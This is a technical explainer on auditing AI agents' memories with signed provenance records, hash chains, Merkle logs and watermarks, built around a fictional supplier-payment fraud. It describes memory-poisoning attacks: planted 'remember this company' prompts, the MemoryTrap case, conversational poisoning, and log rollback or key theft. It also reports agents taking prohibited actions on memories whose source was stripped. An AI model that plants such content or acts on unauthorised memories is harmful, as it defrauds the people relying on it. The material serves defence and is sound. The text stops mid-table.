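# Auditing what AI agents do with their memories: signed records and plain stored text

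## How agents use memory, and why plain text is hard to audit

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop and lets the model call tools, for example to search the web, read email, change a setting or pay an invoice. In the simplest design, the agent starts each session with only its instructions and the current task, and it loses whatever it learned when the session ends. Many agents now also have a memory, which lets them store information in one session and retrieve it in later ones. A coding assistant can then follow a project's conventions for weeks, and a personal assistant doesn't have to ask for the same preference twice.

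Memory makes an agent's behaviour harder to explain. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that an engineer can judge an agent without memory one session at a time. If the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised, the agent behaved well. This test fails once a stored note can authorise an action, because the note may have become unreliable weeks before an otherwise clean session. To establish afterwards how such an action came about, an auditor has to trace the note back to the session that produced it and to whatever the agent was reading at the time.

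### Write, retrieve, act

An agent uses memory in three steps. The first is writing, when it turns part of a session into a note for later. The note may draw on the user's words, a document, a tool's output or the agent's own conclusions. A language model picks out what seems useful and rephrases it, seldom copying the original.

In a later session, software retrieves a limited number of stored notes that share words with the current task or are close to it in meaning, and pastes them into the model's prompt. The model then reads the prompt and produces an answer or a tool call. Some tool calls are consequential actions, which have effects outside the conversation, such as making a payment or transferring data.

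Researchers have studied how agents retrieve, write and act on memories far more than how to account for these steps. In the corpus that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 works deal with retrieval, 200 with writing and 141 with acting, while 88 deal with auditing and 27 with rolling back a decision based on bad state. One work can count under several headings, and Ding and colleagues present the corpus as a map of the field rather than a census, so the numbers show proportions at best.

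### A payment to a new account

In a fictional case, a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent to deal with its suppliers. On 3 March, while looking up delivery times, the agent reads a claim on a web page that one of the suppliers, Norvale Fittings, has changed its bank account. The agent saves the claim to its memory in its own words. On 24 March, an invoice from Norvale arrives. The agent searches its memory for the supplier's name, finds the note and pays the new account. In April, Norvale asks why it hasn't been paid.

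An investigator who opens the agent's memory finds one line:

> Norvale Fittings has changed its bank account. Pay invoices to the account ending 4471.

The claim might have come from Norvale's own e-mail, from a colleague in accounts, from a supplier database or from a stranger. Somebody might have edited the line last week. It would look the same in every case. Now suppose that the agent had stored the note as a structured record:

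```
id:          mem-0417
content:     Norvale Fittings has changed its bank account.
             Pay invoices to the account ending 4471.
writer:      purchasing agent
origin:      outside content
source:      web page (saved copy, hash 9c1e...)
written:     3 March 2026, 10:42
made from:   no earlier memories
signature:   5f7a... (purchasing agent's key)
```

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a research system with similar fields, where each entry holds its writer, a hash of the source data, a trust level, a list of parent entries, a time and a signature over all the other fields. With these fields, the investigator can work out more of what happened, but not all of it.

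| Question | Plain stored text | Signed memory record |
|---|---|---|
| What does the memory contain now? | Answerable | Answerable |
| Has anyone changed it since the agent wrote it? | Not answerable | Answerable, by checking the signature |
| Who wrote it, and when? | Not answerable | Answerable, if the writer's key and clock are sound |
| What kind of source did the content come from? | A guess from the wording | Answerable, if the label was right at the time of writing |
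| Which page was it? | Not answerable | Answerable, if the company kept a copy |
| Which earlier memories went into it? | Not answerable | Answerable, if the list is complete |
| Did the agent retrieve it before the payment? | Not answerable | Needs a separate log |
| Did it cause the payment? | Not answerable | Needs further evidence |

The record above shows why the conditions in the right-hand column matter. It correctly lists the purchasing agent as the writer, but the claim began with whoever wrote the web page. Ouyang and Hou's design centers on this problem. When an agent rewords outside material and saves the result under its own key, the signature is genuine, but checking the signature alone cannot reveal the outside source.

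When a memory is stored as plain text, the company may still have other evidence for an investigator to use, such as a transcript of the 3 March session or a record of the pages the agent fetched. But the agent saved the point in its own words, so the investigator has to match a paraphrase against weeks of transcripts, and a plausible match does not prove where the memory came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey of agent records, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, that when a system stores a memory without data on its source and how the content changed, later checks can examine only the surface of the text.

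Ding and colleagues write that most memory systems explicitly represent only the remembered content, so auditors have to guess afterwards which memory led to a behaviour. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the problem for the sake of accuracy rather than security. They argue that when memories are stored as flat text, the model has to infer where a retrieved item came from while composing an answer.

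There are measurements of how often the source drops out and of what follows when it does. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of session histories from customer-service tasks. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it and in the other it comes only from a source that may not authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. They ran the pairs through 49 set-ups, combining seven sets of instructions for writing memories with seven language models. In 48 of them at least one claim from a non-authorising source came out as a memory that implied more authority than the source had. (The remaining set-up stored none of those claims, so it had nothing to get wrong.)

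On average, the models stored the claim without its source's limits in 17.8% of the non-authorising cases, a much lower rate than 48 of 49. They left the claim out in 74.0% of cases and kept it with its source intact in 8.2%, so roughly two in three of the claims that reached memory lost their source's limits. These rates come from tests of instructions adapted from systems such as Mem0 and LangMem to a common interface, so they are not failure rates for the products themselves.

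Zhan and colleagues then gave seven models memories with the source removed, along with a task that needed the remembered value. The models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases where the source did not authorise it, and the corresponding permitted action in 49.4% of cases where the user had stated the claim. The two rates are almost equal, as one would expect if nothing in a memory's text distinguishes the two situations. Restoring the source in the memory's wording helped only somewhat, as models still took the prohibited action in 40.5% of cases.

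### What a summary destroys

An agent that keeps writing notes soon has too many, so memory systems merge them. Suppose that on 15 March, between the reading and the payment, the purchasing agent condenses thirty notes about suppliers into one:

> Supplier payment details checked and current. Norvale Fittings: account ending 4471.

Twenty-nine of the notes came from e-mails and the company's database, and one came from the web page. The summary lists only one writer, the agent, and one date, 15 March. It doesn't show which source supplied which detail, and the word "checked" now applies to an account number that nobody checked. If the system deletes the thirty notes to save space, nobody can recover the sources from the summary.

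Let *C* be the step that turns a history into a stored memory. Suppose an employee enters the new account number in history *H*₁, and a web page supplies it in history *H*₂. If *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂) = *m*, any test that takes only *m* as input must return the same answer for both histories, however good the classifier or investigator is. Telling the histories apart requires information from outside *m*.

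Summarizing can also turn three notes that all trace back to one web page into a single confident statement that appears to rest on three observations. Ding and colleagues call this corroboration laundering. They say that provenance, the recorded history of a memory, is usually the first thing lost when systems consolidate their notes.

A summary can keep track of its sources, however. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, each new memory inherits the identifiers of the memories and sources the agent had in view. In its running example, a poisoned document leads to a memory, which is then summarized, and the summary still carries the identifiers of what it came from. If the purchasing agent's memory had worked this way, the 15 March summary would list thirty parents, and the investigator could trace one of them to the web page.

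### Reported cases

Outside the laboratory, companies have tried to plant content in AI assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in a 60-day period. The companies had placed the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found that the companies, which spanned more than a dozen industries, were all real businesses promoting themselves rather than criminal groups.

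These are counts of attempts. Microsoft's researchers found the prompts in links, mostly in e-mail traffic, and did not report how many assistants had stored the instruction. They add that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. They advise security teams mainly to search e-mail, chat and click records for suspicious links. An auditor can conclude from such a search that a user may have clicked a link and that a memory may have changed. The case also complicates origin labels, because the planted request reached the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a label of "user" would have been right about the channel but wrong about who wrote the request.

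Cisco disclosed a vulnerability that its researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post by one of those researchers for the software-security foundation OWASP, calls it MemoryTrap. After a user worked with an untrusted code repository, altered memories could persist across every project and session on the machine, even after a restart. In the demonstration, the affected assistant advised storing a secret access key directly in shared source code, offered to set up the insecure files and gave no warning. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, the model's highest-priority instructions, and the model treated those lines as the user's own.

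Since version 2.1.50, Anthropic no longer places user memories in the system prompt. It told Cisco that it regards the machine's user as fully trusted, and that scripts running under the user's account may change settings and memories by design. That boundary is defensible for a tool on a personal computer, but it means an investigator can learn little from a file's location and owner about whether a person, the agent or a script wrote a given line. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler singles out the mixing of untrusted with trusted data as "incredibly hard to trace", since the result looks like normal reasoning.

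IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that attackers do not yet use the technique broadly and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. This assessment rests on the view of David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, not on a count of incidents. It is consistent with Microsoft's finding if "attackers" means only criminals and spies. Kasabji also notes that a poisoned memory may leave no malware or stolen password for existing tools to detect. If companies keep memories as plain stored text, a low number of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred.

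### Auditing and enforcement

A company can use the history of a memory for enforcement and auditing. Enforcement prevents an action. For example, software checks the proposed payment to Norvale on 24 March, detects that the account number comes from outside content, and refuses the payment or asks an employee to confirm it. Auditing begins after the money has gone and someone wants to know why. Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction, describing enforcement as keeping untrusted influence away from sensitive actions and audit as reconstructing what happened.

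Ouyang and Hou's system is mainly an enforcement system. It refuses a sensitive tool call when the memories that justify the call derive from an untrusted outside source. It has to decide during the session, using the labels available then. Wrongly allowing a call can lose money, and wrongly refusing one can block a legitimate update, since suppliers do sometimes change banks. An auditor has more time and can use evidence that did not exist on 24 March, such as a telephone call to Norvale, but an audit does not recover the money.

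A gate that blocks payments prevents some losses, but without records nobody can explain the ones it misses. Records alone help a company explain its losses but don't prevent them. IT Pro reports that Kasabji advises doing some of both, by recording where and when each memory originated and having a person check irreversible actions, such as payments, before they happen.

### Five claims an audit must establish

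To conclude that the web page led to the payment, the investigator has to establish five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Nobody has altered the record, and the investigator knows who wrote it. If an employee could have changed the account number on 20 March without leaving a trace, the inquiry may be looking at the wrong suspect.
2. The origin label is right. The software that labelled the note on 3 March might have mistaken the web page for the output of a trusted supplier database. A signature would then protect the wrong label as firmly as it would the right one.
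3. The origin survived rewriting. The first note may have carried the label "outside content", while the summary of 15 March carries only "agent".
4. The log shows what reached the decision. A correct record in the store proves nothing about 24 March unless the agent retrieved it, in that version, before it paid.
5. The memory influenced the action. The invoice itself might have listed the account ending 4471, in which case the agent could have paid it with or without the note.

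The claims need different kinds of evidence. Software can record what an agent stored and retrieved as it happens. A classifier or a person must judge whether a label is right, and may get it wrong. It is even harder to establish whether a memory influenced a decision. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that a step took place, but not that the outcome would have differed without it. Testing that requires replaying the decision with the memory removed, or running a comparable test. Asking the agent is not enough, because a model may act on a memory it never mentions.

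### The cryptographic tools

Several old tools help with the first claim and help protect the log that the fourth depends on. *MutMem* (2026), a paper on authorised changes to agent memory, notes that tamper-evident logging predates agent memory and cites signatures and Merkle trees as prior art.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives an entirely different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash. An investigator who has a saved copy of a web page can confirm that it is the page the agent read by hashing the copy and comparing the result with the recorded hash. If nobody saved the page, it can't be recovered from the hash alone. Storing a hash beside a record doesn't protect the record, because anyone who changes the record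 can also compute a new hash.

A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. The writer uses a private key to compute a signature over the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Only a holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. If the purchasing agent signed the note and someone later replaces 4471 with another number, the check fails.

A shared-key authentication code does a similar job with one secret key, which the writer and the checker both hold. It is faster to compute, but anyone who can check a code can also create one. If the manufacturer and its software supplier share the key, the code cannot show an outsider which of them wrote the record.

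Signatures protect entries one at a time. A hash chain protects their sequence, by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. For entry *i* with content *e*ᵢ, the hash is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *H* is the hash function. Here is a chain for the Norvale payment, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
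| 1 | 3 March: agent stores mem-0417, origin "outside content" | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 24 March: search for "Norvale" returns mem-0417 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 24 March: agent pays the account ending 4471 | 7be2 | d905 |

Suppose somebody changes the origin in entry 1 to "user", and the hash of entry 1 becomes 3f68. It no longer matches the a41c in entry 2. To hide the change, they must also recompute entries 2 and 3, which anyone who controls the whole log can do. The chain is therefore convincing only if someone else, such as an outside auditor, already holds a copy of d905. That copy also guards against the simpler trick of deleting entry 3 so that the log appears to end before the payment.

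To build a Merkle tree instead, software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the company needs to supply about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million, and it need not disclose the other entries. Ouyang and Hou use a Merkle log in a format that internet engineers developed for public registers of website certificates.

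These tools all work on strings of characters, so a signature over a false account number verifies just as well as one over the true number. Few agent systems seem to use even this much protection for their logs. Wang and colleagues found no report of signing or tamper evidence in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed. A log without either is only as trustworthy as the party that keeps it.

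## What a signature on a memory record proves

An investigator who opens the note about Norvale's bank account needs to know whether it is still the note that the agent saved on 3 March, and which person or program saved it. A signature can establish both if the right party held the key. Software publishers routinely sign their packages for the same reason, but the practice has been slow to spread to agents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. It found that researchers had only weakly connected signing to agent security, and it lists the integrity of lasting memory among the field's weaknesses.

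### The fields of a signed record

The record format that Ouyang and Hou designed for MemLineage has eleven fields. Here is the supplier note in that format, with invented values and with hashes cut to four characters:

| Field | Supplier note | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | mem-0417 | A unique name for the entry |
| Content | Norvale Fittings has changed its bank account. Pay invoices to the account ending 4471. | The stored text |
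| Writer | agent: purchasing | The user, agent, tool or outside party whose key signs the entry |
| Source hash | 9c1e | A hash of the original data, here the web page |
| Context hash | b27d | A hash of the prompt the model was reading when it wrote the note |
| Trust level | 3 | A number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) |
| Parents | mem-0416 | Entries the model had in view at the time |
| Weights | 1.0 | An estimate, from 0 to 1, of each parent's influence |
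| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42 | The time on the writer's clock |
| Nonce | e03a | 16 random bytes, new for every entry |
| Signature | 5f7a | A signature over the ten fields above |

Unlike the simpler record shown earlier, this one lists a parent memory, mem-0416, because Ouyang and Hou's system can store the fetched page as a separate entry. Trust levels 1 and 2 are for text that the model derived from trusted and untrusted entries, respectively, so a paraphrase of a web page would seem to belong at level 2. But in Ouyang and Hou's test with an outside supplier document, the summary received level 3. Either value marks the note as untrusted, but an auditor comparing thousands of records needs to know which rule the software followed.

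The context hash, like the source hash, is useful only if the company kept the original. The investigator can use a saved copy of the prompt to see what else it contained, for example an e-mail from Norvale that gave the old account number. The recorded time comes from the agent's clock, and the signature protects that value even if the clock was wrong. The nonce gives two notes with the same wording different signatures and lets software recognise a copy of an old record.

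The signature covers the trust level, so nobody without the key can later change a 3 to a 0 and have the record still pass the check. A label stored beside the text doesn't have this protection. If the software assigned the wrong level on 3 March, however, the record will still pass.

To check a record, the software looks up the writer's public key in a registry, which matches names to keys, and discards the record if the signature fails. Anyone who can edit the registry can therefore change who appears to have written a record. After mistakes in early development, Ouyang and Hou made their registry reject a second registration under an existing name and moved key replacement into a separate command.

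### Why the encoding must be canonical

A signature covers a string of bytes, so software has to convert the eleven-field record into bytes before signing it. Months later, an auditor's program has to produce the same bytes from the same record. An encoding is canonical if it allows only one way to write each record.

Many common data formats let a program list the fields in any order or write the same number in a longer or shorter form. If an auditor's program used a different order from the signer's, it would compute different bytes and report tampering where there was none.

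It is worse if two different records produce the same bytes, because one signature then fits both. Suppose a program joins the content, the session number and the time with nothing between them:

```
"...account ending 4471"   + "20" + time  =  "...account ending 447120" + time
"...account ending 44712"  + "0"  + time  =  "...account ending 447120" + time
```

An attacker could change the account number by moving one digit across the boundary, and the signature would still verify.

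Ouyang and Hou prevent both problems with a strict variant of CBOR, a compact binary data format. The variant fixes the order of fields, the form of integers and the encoding of empty lists. When *MutMem* signs a change to a memory, it gives every field a fixed width except the company's identifier, and puts that identifier's length before it. It also stores decimal weights as whole numbers of thousandths, so two programming languages cannot produce different last digits.

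### Who can check and who can forge

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, uses a shared-key code called HMAC-SHA256 instead of a signature. A signing service on the company's server holds a secret key *K* and computes a tag for each new memory:

*tag* = HMAC(*K*; content, session number, time)

When the agent retrieves a memory, the server recomputes the tag with the same key and leaves the memory out if the new tag doesn't match the stored one. Sharma tested this on 15 invented questions about company policy. Attackers who wrote false policies straight into the database succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases without a defence, and in none with the tags. This is expected because an attacker without *K* has to guess a 256-bit number.

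The tag covers less than Ouyang and Hou's signature because it leaves out the writer, the origin and the parents. If the company kept an origin label beside the text, anyone with access to the database could change the label and the tag would still verify. The published formula also shows no separators between the three inputs, so whoever implements it has to add them, for the reason given above.

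The larger difference appears when an outsider has to check the records. Suppose Norvale and the manufacturer disagree about who should bear the loss and appoint an independent auditor. If the manufacturer keeps *K* to itself, the auditor must trust the manufacturer's claim that the tags are valid. If it gives the auditor *K*, the auditor can check the tags but can also forge them.

MemLineage and *MutMem* both use Ed25519, a public-key signature scheme. The auditor needs only the public key to check records, and that key can't be used to forge them. But the manufacturer holds the private key, so in April it could invent a note, date it 3 March and sign it, and the signature would be valid. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence that left the company's control at the time, such as a hash of the log that an outside party received in March.

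Speed is a weak reason to prefer the shared key. Sharma puts the time to check a tag at under a microsecond. Ouyang and Hou measured medians of 27.5 microseconds to make an Ed25519 signature and 80.8 to check one, on a single processor core. A call to a large language model takes roughly a tenth of a second to a second, so checking eight retrieved memories adds little delay with either method.

A shared key is also harder to replace. Sharma recommends a new *K* every 30 to 90 days and accepts that this invalidates all earlier memories. On a 30-day schedule, the tag on the supplier note would stop verifying by 2 April, just as Norvale starts asking about its money. The company could archive the old key for audits, but it could then still forge old records. With a public-key scheme, it can destroy the old private key and keep the public one, so the old records can still be checked but no one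 can add to them.

### Signing changes to a memory's ranking

A signature on a record protects its text, but an attacker may not need to change the text. Suppose the agent's memory holds two notes about Norvale, one with the old account and one with the account ending 4471, and its software ranks them partly by a stored weight. On 20 March somebody edits the database and triples the weight of the false note, so the agent now finds that note first. Both signatures still verify because they don't cover the weight.

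*MutMem* deals with this kind of change. It begins by separating four properties, which are easy to state for the supplier note:

- Retention: the note and its history are still in the store.
- Authorization: only the party entitled to change its weight has done so.
- Integrity: any other change shows up when somebody checks.
- Truth: Norvale really has changed its bank account.

Cryptography can support claims that a memory was retained, authorized and unaltered, but it can't establish that the memory is true. If an auditor's report calls a memory "verified", readers may assume all four.

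In *MutMem*'s system, the weight of a memory rises or falls with experience. After the agent uses a memory, the system records a signed outcome of +1 or −1. It adds up all the outcomes for that memory and uses the hyperbolic tangent to squeeze the sum into the range from −1 to 1:

*j* = tanh(sum of outcomes)

The new weight is then

*w*′ = *w* · exp(0.2 · *j*)

with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 3.0. A memory with a weight of 1.000 and one good outcome moves to 1.165. The floor means that bad outcomes make a memory rarer in search results without removing it.

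Each time a memory's weight changes, the system signs two items. It first adds an entry to the memory's history that records the change. It then computes a hash over the company, the memory's identifier, the old weight, the new weight and the hash of that history entry. It signs both the entry and this second hash with the key of its "housekeeper", an internal account that also signs other system events. Nobody can reuse the second signature for another company, memory or pair of weights, because changing any of these would change the hash. The changes also form a hash chain, so if somebody edits the stored weight directly, it no longer matches the end of the signed chain.

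In a test, the system's database rejected seven kinds of improper change, including direct edits, signatures copied from another memory or another company, weights outside the permitted range, and attempts to start a second branch of the chain. The tester then bypassed these controls and altered four stored values: a field in the chain, a signature, the current weight and the identity of the signing key. The checking software detected all four changes. After the tester restored the original values, all nine chains in the test database verified again, both in the database and in a separate checking program.

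Over 20 signed changes on one machine, the median time was 4.865 milliseconds, and the average change took up about 966 bytes, not counting database indexes. The test had no unsigned version to compare with, so these figures cover the time and storage for the whole transaction, not how much the cryptography adds.

Walid Saidi, an independent researcher, built the system, designed the tests and ran them. The tests therefore show that the software catches the kinds of tampering its developer had in mind, which is weaker evidence than a test by somebody trying to get past it. A signed change shows that the system applied its rule to the recorded outcomes when it changed the weight, but those outcomes may be misleading, and no tamper test would reveal that. If the system had counted the payment of 24 March as a success because the bank accepted it, the false note would have gained weight under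 the rule until Norvale complained.

### A stolen key

All three designs depend on attackers not having the signing key. Ouyang and Hou place key theft outside their threat model. *MutMem* acknowledges that a thief could authorise malicious changes until the company revokes the key and recovers. Sharma suggests replacing keys at least every seven days if a company fears someone could break into the signing service.

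Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's key on 10 March and the company discovers this in April. Every record signed with that key is now doubtful, even those dated before 10 March, because the thief can backdate new records. The investigator can confirm that a record predates the theft only with evidence from outside the company. For example, if an auditor received the root of the log on 5 March, and the supplier note can be shown to belong to the log with that root, then the note existed before the theft.

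The damage from one theft depends on where the keys are. In Ouyang and Hou's model, the program that runs the agent can hold keys for the user, the agent and other agents that write to the same memory. An attacker who takes over that program can sign as any of them, so the writer field no longer distinguishes the user's notes from the agent's. Personal computers have a similar weakness. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic held that the design allows scripts running under the user's account to change memories. If the signing key were in a file that account could read, such a script could sign its changes too.

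Sharma advises keeping the key in a secrets manager or in dedicated hardware. Suitable hardware prevents an attacker from copying the key. But an attacker who controls the agent's program can still request signatures for as long as the break-in lasts, and those signatures look the same as legitimate ones.

### An administrator who rewrites the database

If a database administrator without the signing key alters the supplier note, the note will fail its next check. Signature checks won't reveal a deleted note, though, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid. The administrator could also restore a backup from 2 March, before the agent read the web page, and every record in the store would verify. Only a chain or tree of hashes reveals the missing records, and only to somebody who has a later hash from a source the administrator doesn't control. *MutMem* likewise acknowledges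 that an attacker who replaces the database and every outside copy of the keys and proofs can present a fully consistent forgery.

*MutMem*'s software checks a memory when an agent retrieves it, but it checks the whole store only when somebody starts a separate full check. Tampering with a memory that no agent retrieves can go unnoticed until somebody runs that check.

### When only a snapshot is left

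Sometimes an investigator has only a copy of the final memory and no log. A company may have deleted the log to save space, or whoever controls the memory may have withheld it. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) designed a watermark for this case in *MEMMARK*. They point out that anyone who controls the copy can rewrite an ordinary field such as "writer" along with the text it describes.

The watermark uses choices that a memory system makes anyway. When a new fact arrives, the system may have several reasonable options for which old note to update, which note to link to the new one, or how to phrase the sentence. MemMark has the language model generate four candidates with a preference weight for each, then uses a secret key to choose among them pseudorandomly, in proportion to the weights. The choices look like ordinary variation to an observer, but someone with the key can replay them and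 recover a hidden number. The system stores the data needed for the replay in the memory records, along with a signed header for each session.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten long conversations, with two memory systems and three language models. They recovered all 40 bits of the hidden number from the final snapshot alone. They recovered 15% of the bits with a wrong key, and none from records that had signed metadata but no watermark. The marked memories were about as useful for answering questions as unmarked ones.

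Signed metadata scored zero because Zhang and colleagues built that version without a hidden number to recover. Its signatures could still confirm that somebody had signed the accompanying data, and an investigator with the public key could likewise verify a MemLineage record found in a snapshot. The comparison shows that signatures and watermarks provide different evidence, not that signatures stop working when the log disappears.

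The watermark also depends on the snapshot still containing the replay data and the signed session headers, which an attacker might remove. When the researchers deleted up to half of the audit records, they could still read every bit carried by the rest, and the checking software reported the missing records. But the bits carried by missing records are lost. In a separate test where half of the log survived, the researchers recovered 51% of the number on average. Edits also damaged the records that remained. In one of the two memory systems, average recovery fell from about 90% under the mildest edits to 47% under the strongest. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who strips the replay data from every record, and they acknowledge that their tests don't cover every way to remove evidence while keeping the memory useful.

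Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion values, enough to give every installation of an agent its own number. The number therefore identifies the memory system whose key steered the choices. For the supplier note, it could show that the manufacturer's agent wrote the sentence, which would help if a copy of the memory turned up elsewhere and the manufacturer denied owning it. It wouldn't identify the web page or its author. Zhang and colleagues warn against taking a successful check as a sign that a memory is true or safe. The investigator also needs the secret key to replay the choices, so the problem with shared keys returns, because anyone who can read the mark can also imitate it in new memories.

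### A valid signature on a false statement

In the supplier case, the agent's software signs the reworded claim as it signs everything else, so nobody has to steal a key or tamper with the database.

A poisoned memory can carry a valid signature. This is ordinary behaviour for a signing system, and tests confirm it. In *MutMem*'s test of poisoned memories, the system stored all 500 planted passages with valid signed records and needed a separate classifier to mark them as suspect. Ouyang and Hou found that signature checks stopped entries planted without a registered key but let through those the agent had signed itself.

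Sharma ran the attack from start to finish. The attacker only talked to the agent, with no access to the database, and the agent wrote the false claim into its own memory through the normal signed path. In all 150 trials, the poisoned memory was among the candidates when another user later asked about the subject. Without a defence, the agent gave the false answer 65.3% of the time. Checking the tags could not stop the attack, because every poisoned memory carried a valid one.

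For this case Sharma adds a defence that doesn't rely on signatures. The system retrieves 20 candidate memories and answers the question five times, each time with five memories drawn at random. A second model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer from the largest group. If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, a draw of five misses it with probability 15/20, or 0.75. For a false majority, the poison has to turn up in at least three of the five draws. With *X* as the number of draws that contain it,

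P(*X* ≥ 3) = 10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104

The false answer should therefore win at most 10.4% of the time. Sharma measured 5.3% in the conversational attack and 8.0% over 450 trials in which a memory was planted directly.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds memories. With three poisoned memories among 20, the bound rises to 68.4%, and with three among 13, the measured rate was 92.7%. The method also needs ten model calls per question instead of one. Sharma, like Saidi, is an independent researcher testing his own design, and he used a language model rather than people to judge the answers.

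Random sampling makes a poisoned memory less likely to prevail, but it doesn't help an investigator trace where the claim came from. The writer field is also unreliable for this. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the software summarised an outside document and stored the summary under the user's key, so a record signed "user" may contain nothing the user typed. If a company wants a signature to prove more, it has to reserve a key for a more demanding act than saving a note. For instance, an employee could use one key only after telephoning a supplier to confirm new bank details. A signature with that key would still not prove that the account belongs to Norvale, but it would show that the employee had vouched for the number, and the investigator would know whom to ask.

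## Classifying a memory's origin when it is written

A signature protects whatever label the software gave a record, so an investigator also needs to know how the software chose that label. Choosing the label is called ingestion classification, and developers build it in two easily confused ways. A channel label records how content reached the agent, for example through a user's message, a company database or a web page. A content judgement estimates, from the words alone, whether the content is malicious or believable.

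The same value in a "trust" field means different things depending on which method set it. If the supplier note's trust is "low", a channel label would mean that the note came from somewhere the company doesn't control, while a content judge would mean that a program flagged the wording as suspicious.

### How each method treats the supplier note

To label the channel of the supplier note, the software only needs to know that the text came through the browsing tool. To judge the content, a set of rules, a trained classifier or a language model has to read the claim itself. The two methods would probably treat the note, and three variations on it, like this:

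| What the agent read | Channel label | Content judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about Norvale's account on a stranger's web page | Outside content | Passes, unless the judge flags every change of bank details |
| The same sentence on Norvale's own website, where it is true | Outside content | The same as above |
| The stranger's claim, after the company's supplier database has copied it | Trusted tool | The same as above |
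| A web page that orders AI assistants to save a new account number | Outside content | Probably refused |

Neither method can distinguish the false claim from the true one, because both claims arrive through the web channel and have the same wording. False notices of a change to a supplier's bank details are a familiar kind of fraud, so a company could set its content judge to flag every claim of such a change, but the judge would then flag Norvale's real announcement too.

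A channel label can mislead when a memory comes from a database. Suppose a company's own database imports company details from the web every night. When the agent queries it over an authenticated connection, the database returns exactly what it holds. The label "trusted tool" is accurate about that last step, but it omits that the details came from a stranger's web page. To avoid this, the database would have to return the origin of each value along with the value.

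The content judge is most useful when a page contains instructions for the agent, because it can detect the attempted attack. A channel label puts that page in the same class as ordinary pages.

### Making channel labels trustworthy

A channel label is unreliable if the sender can choose it. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) uses labels to control who may see a memory, but its method of attaching them also suits origin labels. The agent receives messages through services such as email, team chat and text messaging, and each service authenticates senders by its own identifier, such as an email address or a phone number. Ordinary program code then matches each identifier to one participant. If the code can't determine who was present in a conversation, it doesn't store the memory.

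Liu tested two versions of the system on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. In 200,000 contexts, the model never received a memory that someone present wasn't entitled to see. That result depends on identifying people correctly, and the system doesn't defend against a forged sender or a mistaken match. If a thief had taken over Norvale's mailbox, the thief's emails would have carried Norvale's label.

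Code, not the language model, should issue the identifiers. A model receives its instructions, the user's words and the text of web pages as one long sequence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists nine weaknesses that let attackers plant memories. One is that models can't reliably tell which source a piece of a mixed prompt came from. If the purchasing agent's model filled in the "source" field, it could enter the wrong source by mistake, or text on the web page could lead it to write "supplier database".

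A safer program gives the page an identifier, say web-2291, before the model reads it. The program keeps its own table linking web-2291 to an address, a time and a label. When the agent saves a note, the model supplies the text and the program supplies the identifier. The program still can't detect which parts of the prompt the model drew on. If the prompt held both a web page and a database record, a cautious program would give the note the less trusted of the two labels, even if the model used only the database.

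A writer may also have good reason to change a label. An employee who records a rumour might want to mark it as unconfirmed, for instance. Aegis, an open-source memory system for agents, allows this in one direction only:

*stored level* = min(*level the writer requests*, *highest level the writer may use*)

The employee can lower the rumour to "untrusted", but a browsing tool allowed to write only at "untrusted" can't raise its text to "internal", the level for ordinary user messages. Aegis labels incoming web content, tool output and notes from other agents as untrusted. The rule prevents writers from giving their own text a higher level than they are allowed, but it can't correct a level that the company set too high.

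### A content screen and 360 false statements

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), a study of Aegis, provides the best evidence on what these labels are useful for. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which develops Aegis, and most of the results are unfavorable to the system.

Aegis screens the content of every new memory in four stages. It first checks the size and format, then looks for passwords and other secrets, and then applies fixed rules to detect prompt injection, which is text containing commands aimed at the model. Finally, a language model classifies the riskier writes, including everything from untrusted channels.

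Karunanidhi measured how many injected commands the screen caught and how often it flagged harmless text. Some of the harmless sentences deliberately contained words that often trigger false alarms. Indirect injection means hiding commands in material that the agent reads, such as a tool's output.

| Screen | Direct injection caught | Indirect injection caught | Harmless text with trigger words flagged |
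|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
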